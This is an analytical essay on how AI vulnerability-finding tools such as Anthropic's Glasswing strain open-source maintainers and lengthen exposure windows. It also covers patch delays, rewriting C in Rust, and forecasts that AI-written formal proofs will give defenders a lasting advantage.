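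Garrity, the project's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes because it uses Anthropic's ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard total. The ledger is probably incomplete, since Garrity traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. He also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair to the maintainers because nobody has told them about most of the findings. Still, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed on either count.

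Only two of the 442 CVEs are known to have been exploited. Garrity takes this as evidence that the findings matter little to attackers. But exploitation would also be rare if private reporting worked well, so the low count doesn't establish how dangerous the flaws were.

### The work left to maintainers

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The team behind the OpenSSL encryption library used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was receiving about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, complained in May that its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

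One example of this work comes from curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes receiving 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic in one email on 5 November. The maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

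Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to read through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, which is fast, and many projects have far fewer people. The backwards patch also shows why a project can't simply apply whatever an AI system proposes. If the original code was correct, a test that only confirmed the crash was gone would be of little use.

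Companies can patch their own code faster. In its May update, Anthropic said customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, because they didn't have to coordinate with volunteers.

For open source, Anthropic decided it could no longer check everything itself. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and judge the results themselves, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) explains. This removes a delay at Anthropic but adds to the maintainers' work. Stenberg's team joined willingly, but he writes that it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings remain so minor.

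More money and staff are on the way. IBM and Red Hat have announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, and the security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Anthropic is offering $35 million in Claude credits, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The American government is also building Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports.

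curl has tried opening up the work. Since 20 October its maintainers have handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anybody can suggest a fix. In Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 21 November 2026, he reports that the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Attackers can read the reports too, which seems an acceptable risk for minor flaws but would be a poor one for serious flaws.

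### The exposure window

A system's exposure window runs from the first working exploit until the system installs the fix. Counting from the day somebody discovers the flaw:

exposure window = time to write the fix + time to release it + time to install it − time to a working exploit

Suppose the developers take 3 days to write a fix and 14 more to release it, a company takes another 30 to install it, and an attacker has an exploit after 1 day. The company is exposed for 3 + 14 + 30 − 1 = 46 days. If an AI system writes the fix instantly, the company is still exposed for 43 days. If the company instead installs the fix on the day of its release, it is exposed for 16 days.

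This calculation assumes that the attacker learns of the flaw as soon as the defender does. Often the defender finds it first and keeps it private, and the attacker learns of it from the published fix. If the attacker then needs one day to write an exploit, the exploit appears on day 18, and the window is 47 − 18 = 29 days. Writing the fix faster would also make the exploit arrive sooner, so only faster installation shortens the window.

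Keeping a flaw secret is becoming a less reliable way to protect users. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, and attackers may find the same flaws that other researchers do. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, have also seen researchers independently rediscover flaws found by AI tools. They plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 13 November 2026.

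### Measured delays

Measurements exist for each part of the window, although they come from different software and different organisations.

| Part of the window | Illustration | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 3 days | 45 minutes for the AI systems in DARPA's final; two weeks on average for serious flaws in Glasswing, release by the project included |
| Release to users | 14 days | At least two weeks for one Linux kernel fix to reach Ubuntu and Red Hat |
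| Installation | 30 days | More than 40 days at America's largest companies |
| Working exploit | 1 day | Hours, with Mythos Preview |

Anthropic's average of two weeks for a fix is probably too low because it leaves out the slowest fixes. It dates from May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

The release figure comes from Hackaday's *This Week In Security* of 6 November 2026. Kernel developers fixed a serious flaw in Linux's networking code in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable, and somebody was already scanning the internet for machines with the flaw. Less urgent fixes can wait longer. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), curl received a report of a low-severity flaw on 6 May and planned to publish it with its next release in late June, about seven weeks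 later.

The installation figure is an estimate by Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat vice president, for critical vulnerabilities at Fortune 500 companies. The exploit time comes from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, which reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

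These values add up to 14 + 14 + 40 − 1 = 67 days, longer than in the illustration. Without the first two weeks, the total would still be 53 days. The 67-day total is plausible for a large company, but it is not an average, because nobody measured all four delays for the same flaws.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch is released. The average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation, as measured by the security firm Mandiant, fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. A company that then took 40 days to install the patch would be exposed for 47 days. Much of the fall happened before AI systems could write serious exploits, and a few flaws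 exploited long before their patches can greatly lower the average.

Attackers never exploit most flaws. About 95,000 CVEs had appeared in 2026 by mid-November, and only around 200 were on the American government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. A company that can't install every fix could start with that list, but the government adds a flaw only after attacks have begun. When attackers started using a flaw in OpenSSH in November, the government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

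It isn't clear whether exploitation is growing. A VulnCheck report on the first half of 2026, discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), found many more CVEs than before but no growth in the number exploited. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The two companies count different things over different periods, and both sell products that help customers decide what to patch.

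The supply of exploits is growing. In ten days in October, OpenAI's automated pipeline produced 948 exploits that give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. Other people patched just over 100 kernel flaws of this kind in the same ten days. OpenAI is reporting its findings to the kernel's developers, but an attacker with a similar system would not report theirs.

Defenders also have more fixes to install. Microsoft's November update fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, compared with a monthly average of about 100 the year before. A company can install the fixes together, so the work doesn't grow tenfold, but a larger update changes more code and may break more of the programs that depend on it. Companies test updates for this reason, and testing accounts for some of the 40 days.

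### Organisations with old software and few security staff

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that AI will help well-defended companies far more than the rest. They describe a large group of "trailing-edge organizations" that depend on old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

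Their argument draws partly on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see how this can happen, suppose an attacker has exploits for ten flaws, any one of which is enough to break in, and a company has fixed each flaw with probability d. The chance that at least one exploit still works is 1 − d¹⁰.

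- If the company has fixed half of all flaws, the attacker succeeds 99.9% of the time.
- If it has fixed 90%, the attacker still succeeds 65% of the time.
- If it has fixed 99%, the attacker succeeds about 10% of the time.

The last few fixes therefore bring most of the benefit. A company with automated updates and a large security team might reach 99%. A company that works hard to move from 50% to 90% remains an easy target. Real defences have several layers, which this calculation leaves out.

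Weakly defended organisations have often escaped attack because there were too few skilled attackers. An attacker has a reason to proceed only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If a successful attack on a small firm would yield $20,000 and the chance of success is 5%, the expected gain is $1,000. An attack that takes $3,000 worth of a skilled person's time isn't worth making. AISI reported that a full-length attempt on a simulated network with Claude Opus cost $85. At that cost, attacking the firm would be worthwhile even though its defences haven't changed.

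Murphy and Stone expect many such firms to invest only after a damaging attack. Their case is convincing for firms that run their own servers and custom software, but weaker for those that mainly use cloud services and self-updating devices, which remove much of the installation delay without any effort by the firm. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that large technology companies' spending partly protects their customers, but point out that many customers also run their own software.

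### Devices that nobody patches

Some devices never get a fix. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* notes that much of the software in internet-connected devices has no security team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched at all. The industrial software in power grids, pipelines and chemical plants is often old. Once an exploit exists for a device that never gets a fix, the device stays exposed until somebody replaces or disconnects it.

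Even where a patch is possible, an operator may be afraid to install it. Infrastructure companies often run customised equipment and struggle to test changes to it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA's programme manager says these companies are most interested in the new systems' ability to check their own patches. That could shorten testing, but firmware, the software built into a device, is harder for the systems to work on when only the machine code is available.

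Owners can sometimes block an attack before it reaches the device. The Linux networking flaw depended on packets with optional header fields that legitimate traffic rarely uses. Red Hat and AlmaLinux published firewall rules that drop these packets, so an administrator could protect a machine before its patch was ready. The same rules on a separate firewall could protect an old device behind it. Blocking works only when harmful traffic looks different from normal traffic, which is less likely with a logic bug.

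### Rewriting C in Rust

Patching removes flaws one at a time, whereas translating C programs into Rust, a memory-safe language, could remove many before anyone finds them. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, funds work on automating the translation. The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal by Herbie Bradley, would use AI to rewrite important open-source code.

In Rust, the `copy` function might look like this:

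```rust
fn copy(src: &[u8], dst: &mut [u8]) {
    for i in 0..src.len() {
        dst[i] = src[i];
    }
}
```

Each buffer now carries its own length. If `dst` is too short, the program stops at the first write outside it. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't overwrite adjacent memory. The compiler also rejects ordinary calls in which the two buffers overlap. In the C version, callers had to prevent overlap themselves.

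Rust's rules also prevent flaws like the one in Linux's networking code, where one processor core could free memory while another was still reading it. Ordinary Rust code that did this would not compile.

The translation is difficult because C code often doesn't record the facts that Rust needs. The C version of `copy` receives no length for `dst`, so the translator must work out the length at every place that calls the function. It must also decide which part of the program owns each piece of memory. An easier method is to keep C's pointers and mark the code `unsafe`, which tells Rust's compiler not to enforce its usual memory rules on them. The resulting Rust code has the same memory errors as the original.

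Project Glasswing's results give a rough idea of what a good translation would remove. About two-thirds of the CVEs listed publicly on Anthropic's dashboard in early November were reads or writes outside a buffer, or uses of freed memory. That is close to the 70% estimate for vulnerabilities in general, although it partly reflects Anthropic's choice of projects to scan. Many of the rest would survive a faithful translation:

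- wolfSSL, an encryption library, accepted forged certificates, so an attacker could have run a convincing copy of a bank's website.
- Rocket.Chat, a messaging system, let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers.
- dnsmasq, which many home routers use, could enter an endless loop.

The list also includes memory errors in projects that already use Rust. One was in Firecracker, the Rust program that Amazon uses to run virtual machines, and another was in a Rust file in Suricata, which monitors networks for attacks. Somebody would still need to review a translated program's unsafe code or prove it correct.

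Stenberg noted in November that AI systems had produced Rust rewrites of curl. These rewrites may not behave like the original, whose main source directories contain about 178,000 lines of C. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues did after translating CompCert, but this checks behavior only on the inputs they try. Some programs may also depend on undocumented quirks of the C version.

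People would then have to adopt the new version, which can be slow when applications need changes, as it was with miTLS. A rewritten library therefore has a much better chance of adoption if existing programs can call it exactly as before. Even then, installing it is a bigger change than installing a four-line patch, and the organisations and devices that go longest without patches would probably be the last to get it.

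## Forecasts of verified software and their record

Patches and rewrites can take months to reach the systems that need them, and some never arrive. Many people now expect AI-written proofs to give defenders a more lasting advantage, but few of them say when. Most of the checkable forecasts about AI's skill at writing proofs have been right or too cautious. It is too early to judge predictions that ordinary developers will use verification.

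### Predictions precise enough to check

The earliest forecast with a deadline comes from *Provably Safe AI*, an essay on research priorities that probably dates from August 2024. It predicted that two years later an AI tool might need only an afternoon to turn a specification into verified software. Its example was industrial process control software, a job that might have taken a team a year when the essay was written.

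By late 2026 this was true of short programs. GPT-5.4 had solved 95% of the Lean tasks in Yao's test. Soni reported the nearest industrial case in an October 2026 news item, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said Harmonic's Aristotle took four hours to rebuild some of the software that controls its reactor, starting from a 254-word prompt and one research paper. Soni doesn't report which properties Aristotle proved, if any. Larger proofs still took far longer, at four weeks for Signal and 102 days for xv6.

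Predictions of how much AI would speed up verification look too low. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, which was online by April 2026, called a speed-up of 3 to 10 times over the next few years most plausible without a major push, and 20 times within three years optimistic. The xv6 proof went roughly 15 to 30 times as fast as the one for seL4, though AI was not the only reason. The essay also described AI as unlikely to help much with concurrent systems, but xv6 is such a system, since it runs on several cores. However, xv6 is far too small to test the essay's main prediction, that without a major push, verification would be feasible only for projects well under 500,000 lines.

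ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, also underestimated how fast general AI models would improve. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's early 2024 plan set aside £18 million to train specialised models. General models then improved so quickly that by May 2026 ARIA had moved the money into tools for AI agents to use. EasyProver's results support that decision, since it relied on a general model with no extra training. Ammann, who directs the programme, still finds it hard to forecast which systems AI will be able to verify next.

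Forecasting platforms have asked about both mathematics and software. Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs ...* asks whether AI will be able to turn any published proof into a checkable form before 2030. In December 2024, the community forecast was 85%, from 127 forecasters. The question is still open, but progress since then makes a yes more likely. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company Axiom announced in November 2026 that its agents had formalised the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, in about 16 million lines of Lean. However, handling arbitrary proofs is a demanding requirement, and audits of other large translations found many statements that did not match their sources.

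In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that proof writing would become fully automated "in the next few years" and that formal verification would become mainstream "in the foreseeable future". The first prediction is on track. The CompCert translation needed almost no technical direction from its expert, although xv6 needed much more. The second prediction has no deadline, so it can never be proved false. A Manifold market inspired by his post, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, adds one. In May 2026 the market put the chance at 17%, but this is weak evidence because few people had traded and they were using play money.

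The high forecast for mathematics and the low one for mainstream use are compatible, because proofs could become easy to produce and repeat well before verified software is widespread. Kleppmann himself suspects that culture rather than technology will soon limit adoption.

### Company forecasts and the money behind them

People who sell verification tend to make bolder claims and give vaguer dates. In March 2026 Carina Hong, Axiom's founder, called code verification "probably the next frontier", according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the startup &Truth, said in November that verifiers could now do things that were impossible before. Metz, who interviewed him, writes that &Truth and its rivals are building systems that could verify an application in hours or days, a job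 that takes experts years. Neither founder gave a deadline, and both need customers and investors to believe them.

Galois, a company that does formal verification for governments and businesses, makes the strongest claim. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* says that proving a system correct becomes "the last patch you need". That goes too far, because a proof removes only the flaws its statement covers. The zlib program had a valid proof, but the Lean runtime it used had a buffer overflow that still needed a patch. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* is more careful. It describes verified systems as rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another, and lists the foundations that are still missing.

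DARPA officials are also optimistic. In 2025 the agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, said its work on resilient software was "most likely to be DARPA's impact of the decade". That forecast can't be judged until the decade is over. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* makes the stronger claim that the technology to minimise exploitable flaws already exists. The helicopter trial of seL4 supports this for small systems that engineers can rebuild around a verified core, but not for most existing software. DARPA has no product to sell, but it has a reason to be optimistic because it must justify its programmes.

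Investors have backed these expectations with about $565 million for three companies. Axiom, which has about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and Inc. Russia reports totals of $295 million for Harmonic and $70 million for &Truth. Axiom and Harmonic both began with mathematics, though, and much of their money may have gone there. IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion patching project alone is nearly nine times as large as the three companies' combined funding. Large companies seem to expect patching to remain the main defence for some years.

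The verification companies may also earn money from finding flaws before they earn it from proving software correct. Soni reports that researchers used Aristotle to find critical bugs in PHP, and the discovery set off a worldwide rush to patch. These were probably the two flaws whose fixes led to hundreds of faulty exploits in October.

Public funding is smaller but has a clearer test. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, offers £20 million to find out whether AI can make verified cyber defence practical at scale. ARIA plans to fund three to six teams, each typically of two to four people, to build and prove security-critical software. Each team will get £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice shows that ARIA was still taking applications in the autumn.

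### When more investment helps the defender

Both sides are investing in AI, and it isn't obvious which of them gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, analysed this with a simple model. A piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and fixes them all. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed:

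usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides find equally many. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 10 × 90/100 = 9 usable flaws, because the two sides have rarely found the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each, the number falls to 9, and at 100 it falls to zero. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole border.

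The model counts a flaw as fixed once it is found, which Project Glasswing's experience contradicts. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, points out that better bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally, but only defenders then have to test a fix and install it in old systems that can't easily be switched off. The formula can allow for this if D counts only flaws the defender has fixed. The last column below uses 12%, the share of Anthropic's reported findings with a known fix by November.

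| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable if it fixes half | Usable if it fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, the attacker's total rises until each side has found N/(2f) flaws. When f is a half or less, the total keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so better tools help the attacker throughout. The 12% should rise with time, and some of the reports were not real vulnerabilities. But the calculation shows why fixing flaws faster may matter more to defenders than finding more of them.

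Two other assumptions bias the model in opposite directions. The first is that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Similar AI tools often find the same flaws, as Anthropic's 1,600 duplicates suggest, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. The second is that nobody adds new flaws. A Carnegie Mellon study from January 2026, described in the Indian Express, found that AI coding tools could speed up development but also make code worse. If developers add flaws as fast as they remove them, they never reach the stage at which defence gains.

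Proof could let a defender skip the dangerous middle of this curve, because it rules out a whole class of flaws without anyone finding each one. If developers repeat the proof whenever the code changes, it also rules out new flaws of that kind.

### Cheap proofs and usable specifications

ARIA's call contains the fullest case for expecting verification to overtake attack. Attackers win by driving software into a state that its designers did not intend. If designers can specify all the permitted behaviour and prove that the software keeps to it, attackers have nothing left to find. For most users to become safer as a result, five things would have to be true:

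- Proofs become cheap.
- People, or AI systems they can trust, manage to write the specifications.
- The code that matters is small enough to verify.
- The owners of computers install the verified code.
- Attackers can't get the same results through people, configuration or hardware.

Even if each of these were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But each could be partly met, and that would still protect some systems.

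The forecast with the strongest evidence is that proofs will become cheap. In May 2026 ARIA's call cited a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models solved only 27% of the Lean tasks. Yao's agent solved 95% of a selection from the same benchmark. The best objection is that the large successes are a biased sample. Experts ran most of them, the companies that chose the targets seldom disclose their failures, and Google has not published the cost of the Signal proof. These are good reasons to doubt any particular price but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because several independent groups have produced proofs that anybody can check, on code they did not write for the purpose. As recently as 2024, *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an otherwise very optimistic essay, said that formal methods were for developing code and proofs together, "not to attempt to prove theorems about arbitrary code".

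Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told The Indian Express that it isn't always possible to specify what correct code means. A social media service, for example, has to cope with whatever millions of users do, and its designers may disagree about what should happen.

*Breaking Software Bottlenecks* replies that some properties are desirable in almost any program, such as not crashing, not hanging and not letting an intruder tamper with its data. Others are standard for a type of software. A database, for example, should carry out a bank transfer completely or not at all, so that money never leaves one account without reaching the other. A developer can require this without knowing anything about the bank. Sometimes the law supplies much of the specification. Mehta mentions French researchers who used formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family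 benefits.

This reply works well for memory errors but not for permissions, since a proof that transfers are complete doesn't show that the person who ordered one had a right to the money. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* suggests that people could question several AI models about a proposed specification instead of reading it themselves. That would catch some mistakes, but models with similar training may all miss the same ones.

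### What large codebases would cost

Whether the important code is small enough to verify depends on the cost per line. Verification in the SymCrypt project reportedly cost a few dollars per line. At $3 per line, verifying 200,000 lines would cost $600,000. Verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would cost $120 million, a small fraction of what IBM and Red Hat plan to spend on patching.

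The cost given for SymCrypt probably excludes salaries. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent at most 0.56 person-years on xv6. If a year of an expert's time costs $300,000, their time cost at most $168,000, or about $25 per line of the kernel. xv6 is also a better model for Linux than SymCrypt, because it is a multicore kernel written mostly in C.

Both prices are based on the assumption that a line costs the same in a large program as in a small one. But *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from seL4 that effort grows with the square of code size. The last row below applies this rule, starting from a 10,000-line program that would cost $30,000, or $3 a line. A program 20 times as long would then cost 400 times as much.

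| Assumption | 200,000 lines | 40 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| $3 a line at any size | $600,000 | $120 million |
| $25 a line at any size | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Cost grows with the square of size | $12 million | $480 billion |

Verifying Linux could be anywhere from affordable to impossible, depending mainly on how well the program divides into parts. If engineers could split it into 4,000 components of 10,000 lines, and each proof needed only a short specification of the other components, verification would cost $120 million even under the square rule. If most components depend on the internal details of many others, the cost could be closer to the highest figure. The flat estimate is almost certainly too low, because Linux's developers did not design it to be verified. The square rule is also doubtful at this scale, because it comes from parts of one small kernel and from proofs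 that people wrote by hand.

Costs for cryptography are a poor guide to ordinary C code for several reasons. The lack of a published standard is one, and pointers are another. Consider these two lines of C:

```c
*a = 1;
*b = 2;
```

If a C program writes 1 through pointer `a` and then a different value through pointer `b`, the value at `a` is still 1 only if the two pointers point to different places. A proof about the program has to establish that they do, and ten pointers make 45 pairs that might overlap. Ordinary Rust code can't have two references that can both change the same value at the same time, so a tool such as Aeneas can treat each value separately.

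Concurrency adds work. An encryption function usually runs from start to finish on data that nothing else is changing. But if two threads each take ten steps on shared data, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a third such thread raises the number to more than five trillion. With the logic used for xv6, these orders don't have to be checked one by one, but working out the ownership of each piece of memory took human effort even with AI agents.

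The tools for C are also fragmented. Galois counts dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, of computer memory and of concurrency, so one team often can't use another's proof. It recommends one shared semantics for each major language. A shared semantics would probably cut the cost of later projects more than another isolated proof would, but no single project has much reason to pay for it.

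None of these estimates includes upkeep. If a tenth of Linux changed each year and each changed line cost $3 to prove again, upkeep would add $12 million a year. Changes that broke proofs of other code would add more.

Verifying widely used components is much more realistic than verifying all of Linux. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests five candidates: the SQLite database, libcurl, zlib, and two programs that keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart, KVM and Firecracker. Verifying their combined total of about 560,000 lines would cost $1.7 million at $3 a line or $14 million at $25. Even at ten times the higher figure, governments or large technology companies could easily afford it.

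### Installation, and attacks that need no software flaw

Verified code protects only the people who install it, and installation is already the slowest part of patching. Proof can also slow updates. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's specialists are cautious about updating it because audits take so long. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* describes a scenario in which AI systems replace whole stacks of software from the bottom up, so that new components don't need to reproduce the quirks of old ones. That would make the proofs easier, but it would require owners to change everything at once, which the operators of old industrial equipment are least likely to do.

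ARIA takes a better approach by funding verified parts that owners can add to existing systems. For example, a small verified gateway could sit between the internet and a power station's old controllers and pass on only permitted commands, without any changes to the controllers. The gateway would block many attacks at a modest cost, but it wouldn't help if an engineer connected a laptop directly to the controllers or if a permitted command could itself cause harm.

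Formally verifying the existing code, as the Signal and OSS-Verify teams did, also makes adoption easier, because users have nothing new to install unless the team finds a flaw.

Attackers can also stop relying on software flaws. ARIA excludes phishing and other deception, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical leaks from hardware. It estimates that attacks without help from deception or tampered suppliers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, or £1.5–2 trillion of the £5 trillion it cites for 2020. The percentage comes from two industry reports on breaches and may describe incidents better than losses. Taken at face value, it means that 60–70% of the cost would remain if nobody could exploit software flaws, and that remainder would grow as some attackers switched methods.

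ARIA accepts this and argues that defenders could then concentrate on fewer kinds of attack. Verified software can also limit the damage from those remaining attacks. If a clerk gives away a password, the thief gets the clerk's files, but a verified barrier between systems can still keep the thief out of the payroll. Verification would therefore make many attacks less profitable, though it wouldn't prevent deception.

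### A short transition, a lasting disadvantage, or verified islands

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what it implies. Ammann expects a dangerous but temporary period. She compares it to the millennium bug, the date error that programmers around the world corrected before 2000, and hopes for a similar effort now. The comparison helps show the scale of the work, but the millennium bug had a known deadline and no intelligent opponent. Programmers also knew what a correct date was, so specifying correct behavior was fairly easy.

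Others expect the attacker's advantage to last. Murphy and Stone expect this above all for organisations that are slow to install anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues more generally that an attacker needs only one path through a system, while the defender has to account for all of them. It calls this "OR-of-ANDs", because an attack succeeds if any path works, and a path works only if every step on it does.

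Suppose an attacker has 20 possible paths into a company's systems, each with three steps, and each step independently has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each path has a 12.5% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 93%. Verifying enough software to close half the paths lowers this only to 74%. But if 18 of the 20 paths pass through one component, such as the program that separates virtual machines, verifying that component alone lowers it to 23%. Real paths are not independent, but the example shows that a defender can gain a lot by verifying a small amount of code that many paths depend on.

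Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, looked for long-term changes in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and concluded that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. This is some evidence against the claim that attackers always win, though earlier trends may not continue now that AI can write exploits.

The third possibility is that verified software remains a set of islands surrounded by unverified code. Galois calls what the field has produced so far "islands of trust" and wants to connect them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* instead recommends choosing the islands carefully, and favors small, widely used libraries with a plan for adoption. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* warns against paying a handful of people to mass-produce verified replacements for popular software. It recommends funding tools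 for the AI systems of a year or two from now, and software that people depend on for banking, energy and private messages.

Verified software is best described as islands in late 2026, and probably for the next few years, since existing proofs cover single programs, small kernels and parts of libraries. Some organisations may also remain at a disadvantage to attackers for longer than others. A cloud company that controls its own software could verify the barriers between its customers and install them within weeks, so its disadvantage might be brief. A factory whose controllers can't be updated could remain at a disadvantage until it replaces the machines.

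ARIA's programme should provide some of the missing evidence. In each eight-week cycle, its teams spend six weeks building and proving a system, an independent team spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026 and all end by November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles. The optimistic forecasts will look much stronger if the attackers fail while the targets grow from small components to large concurrent systems. Repeated break-ins through gaps in the specifications would instead show that easier proofs solve less of the problem than their supporters expect.
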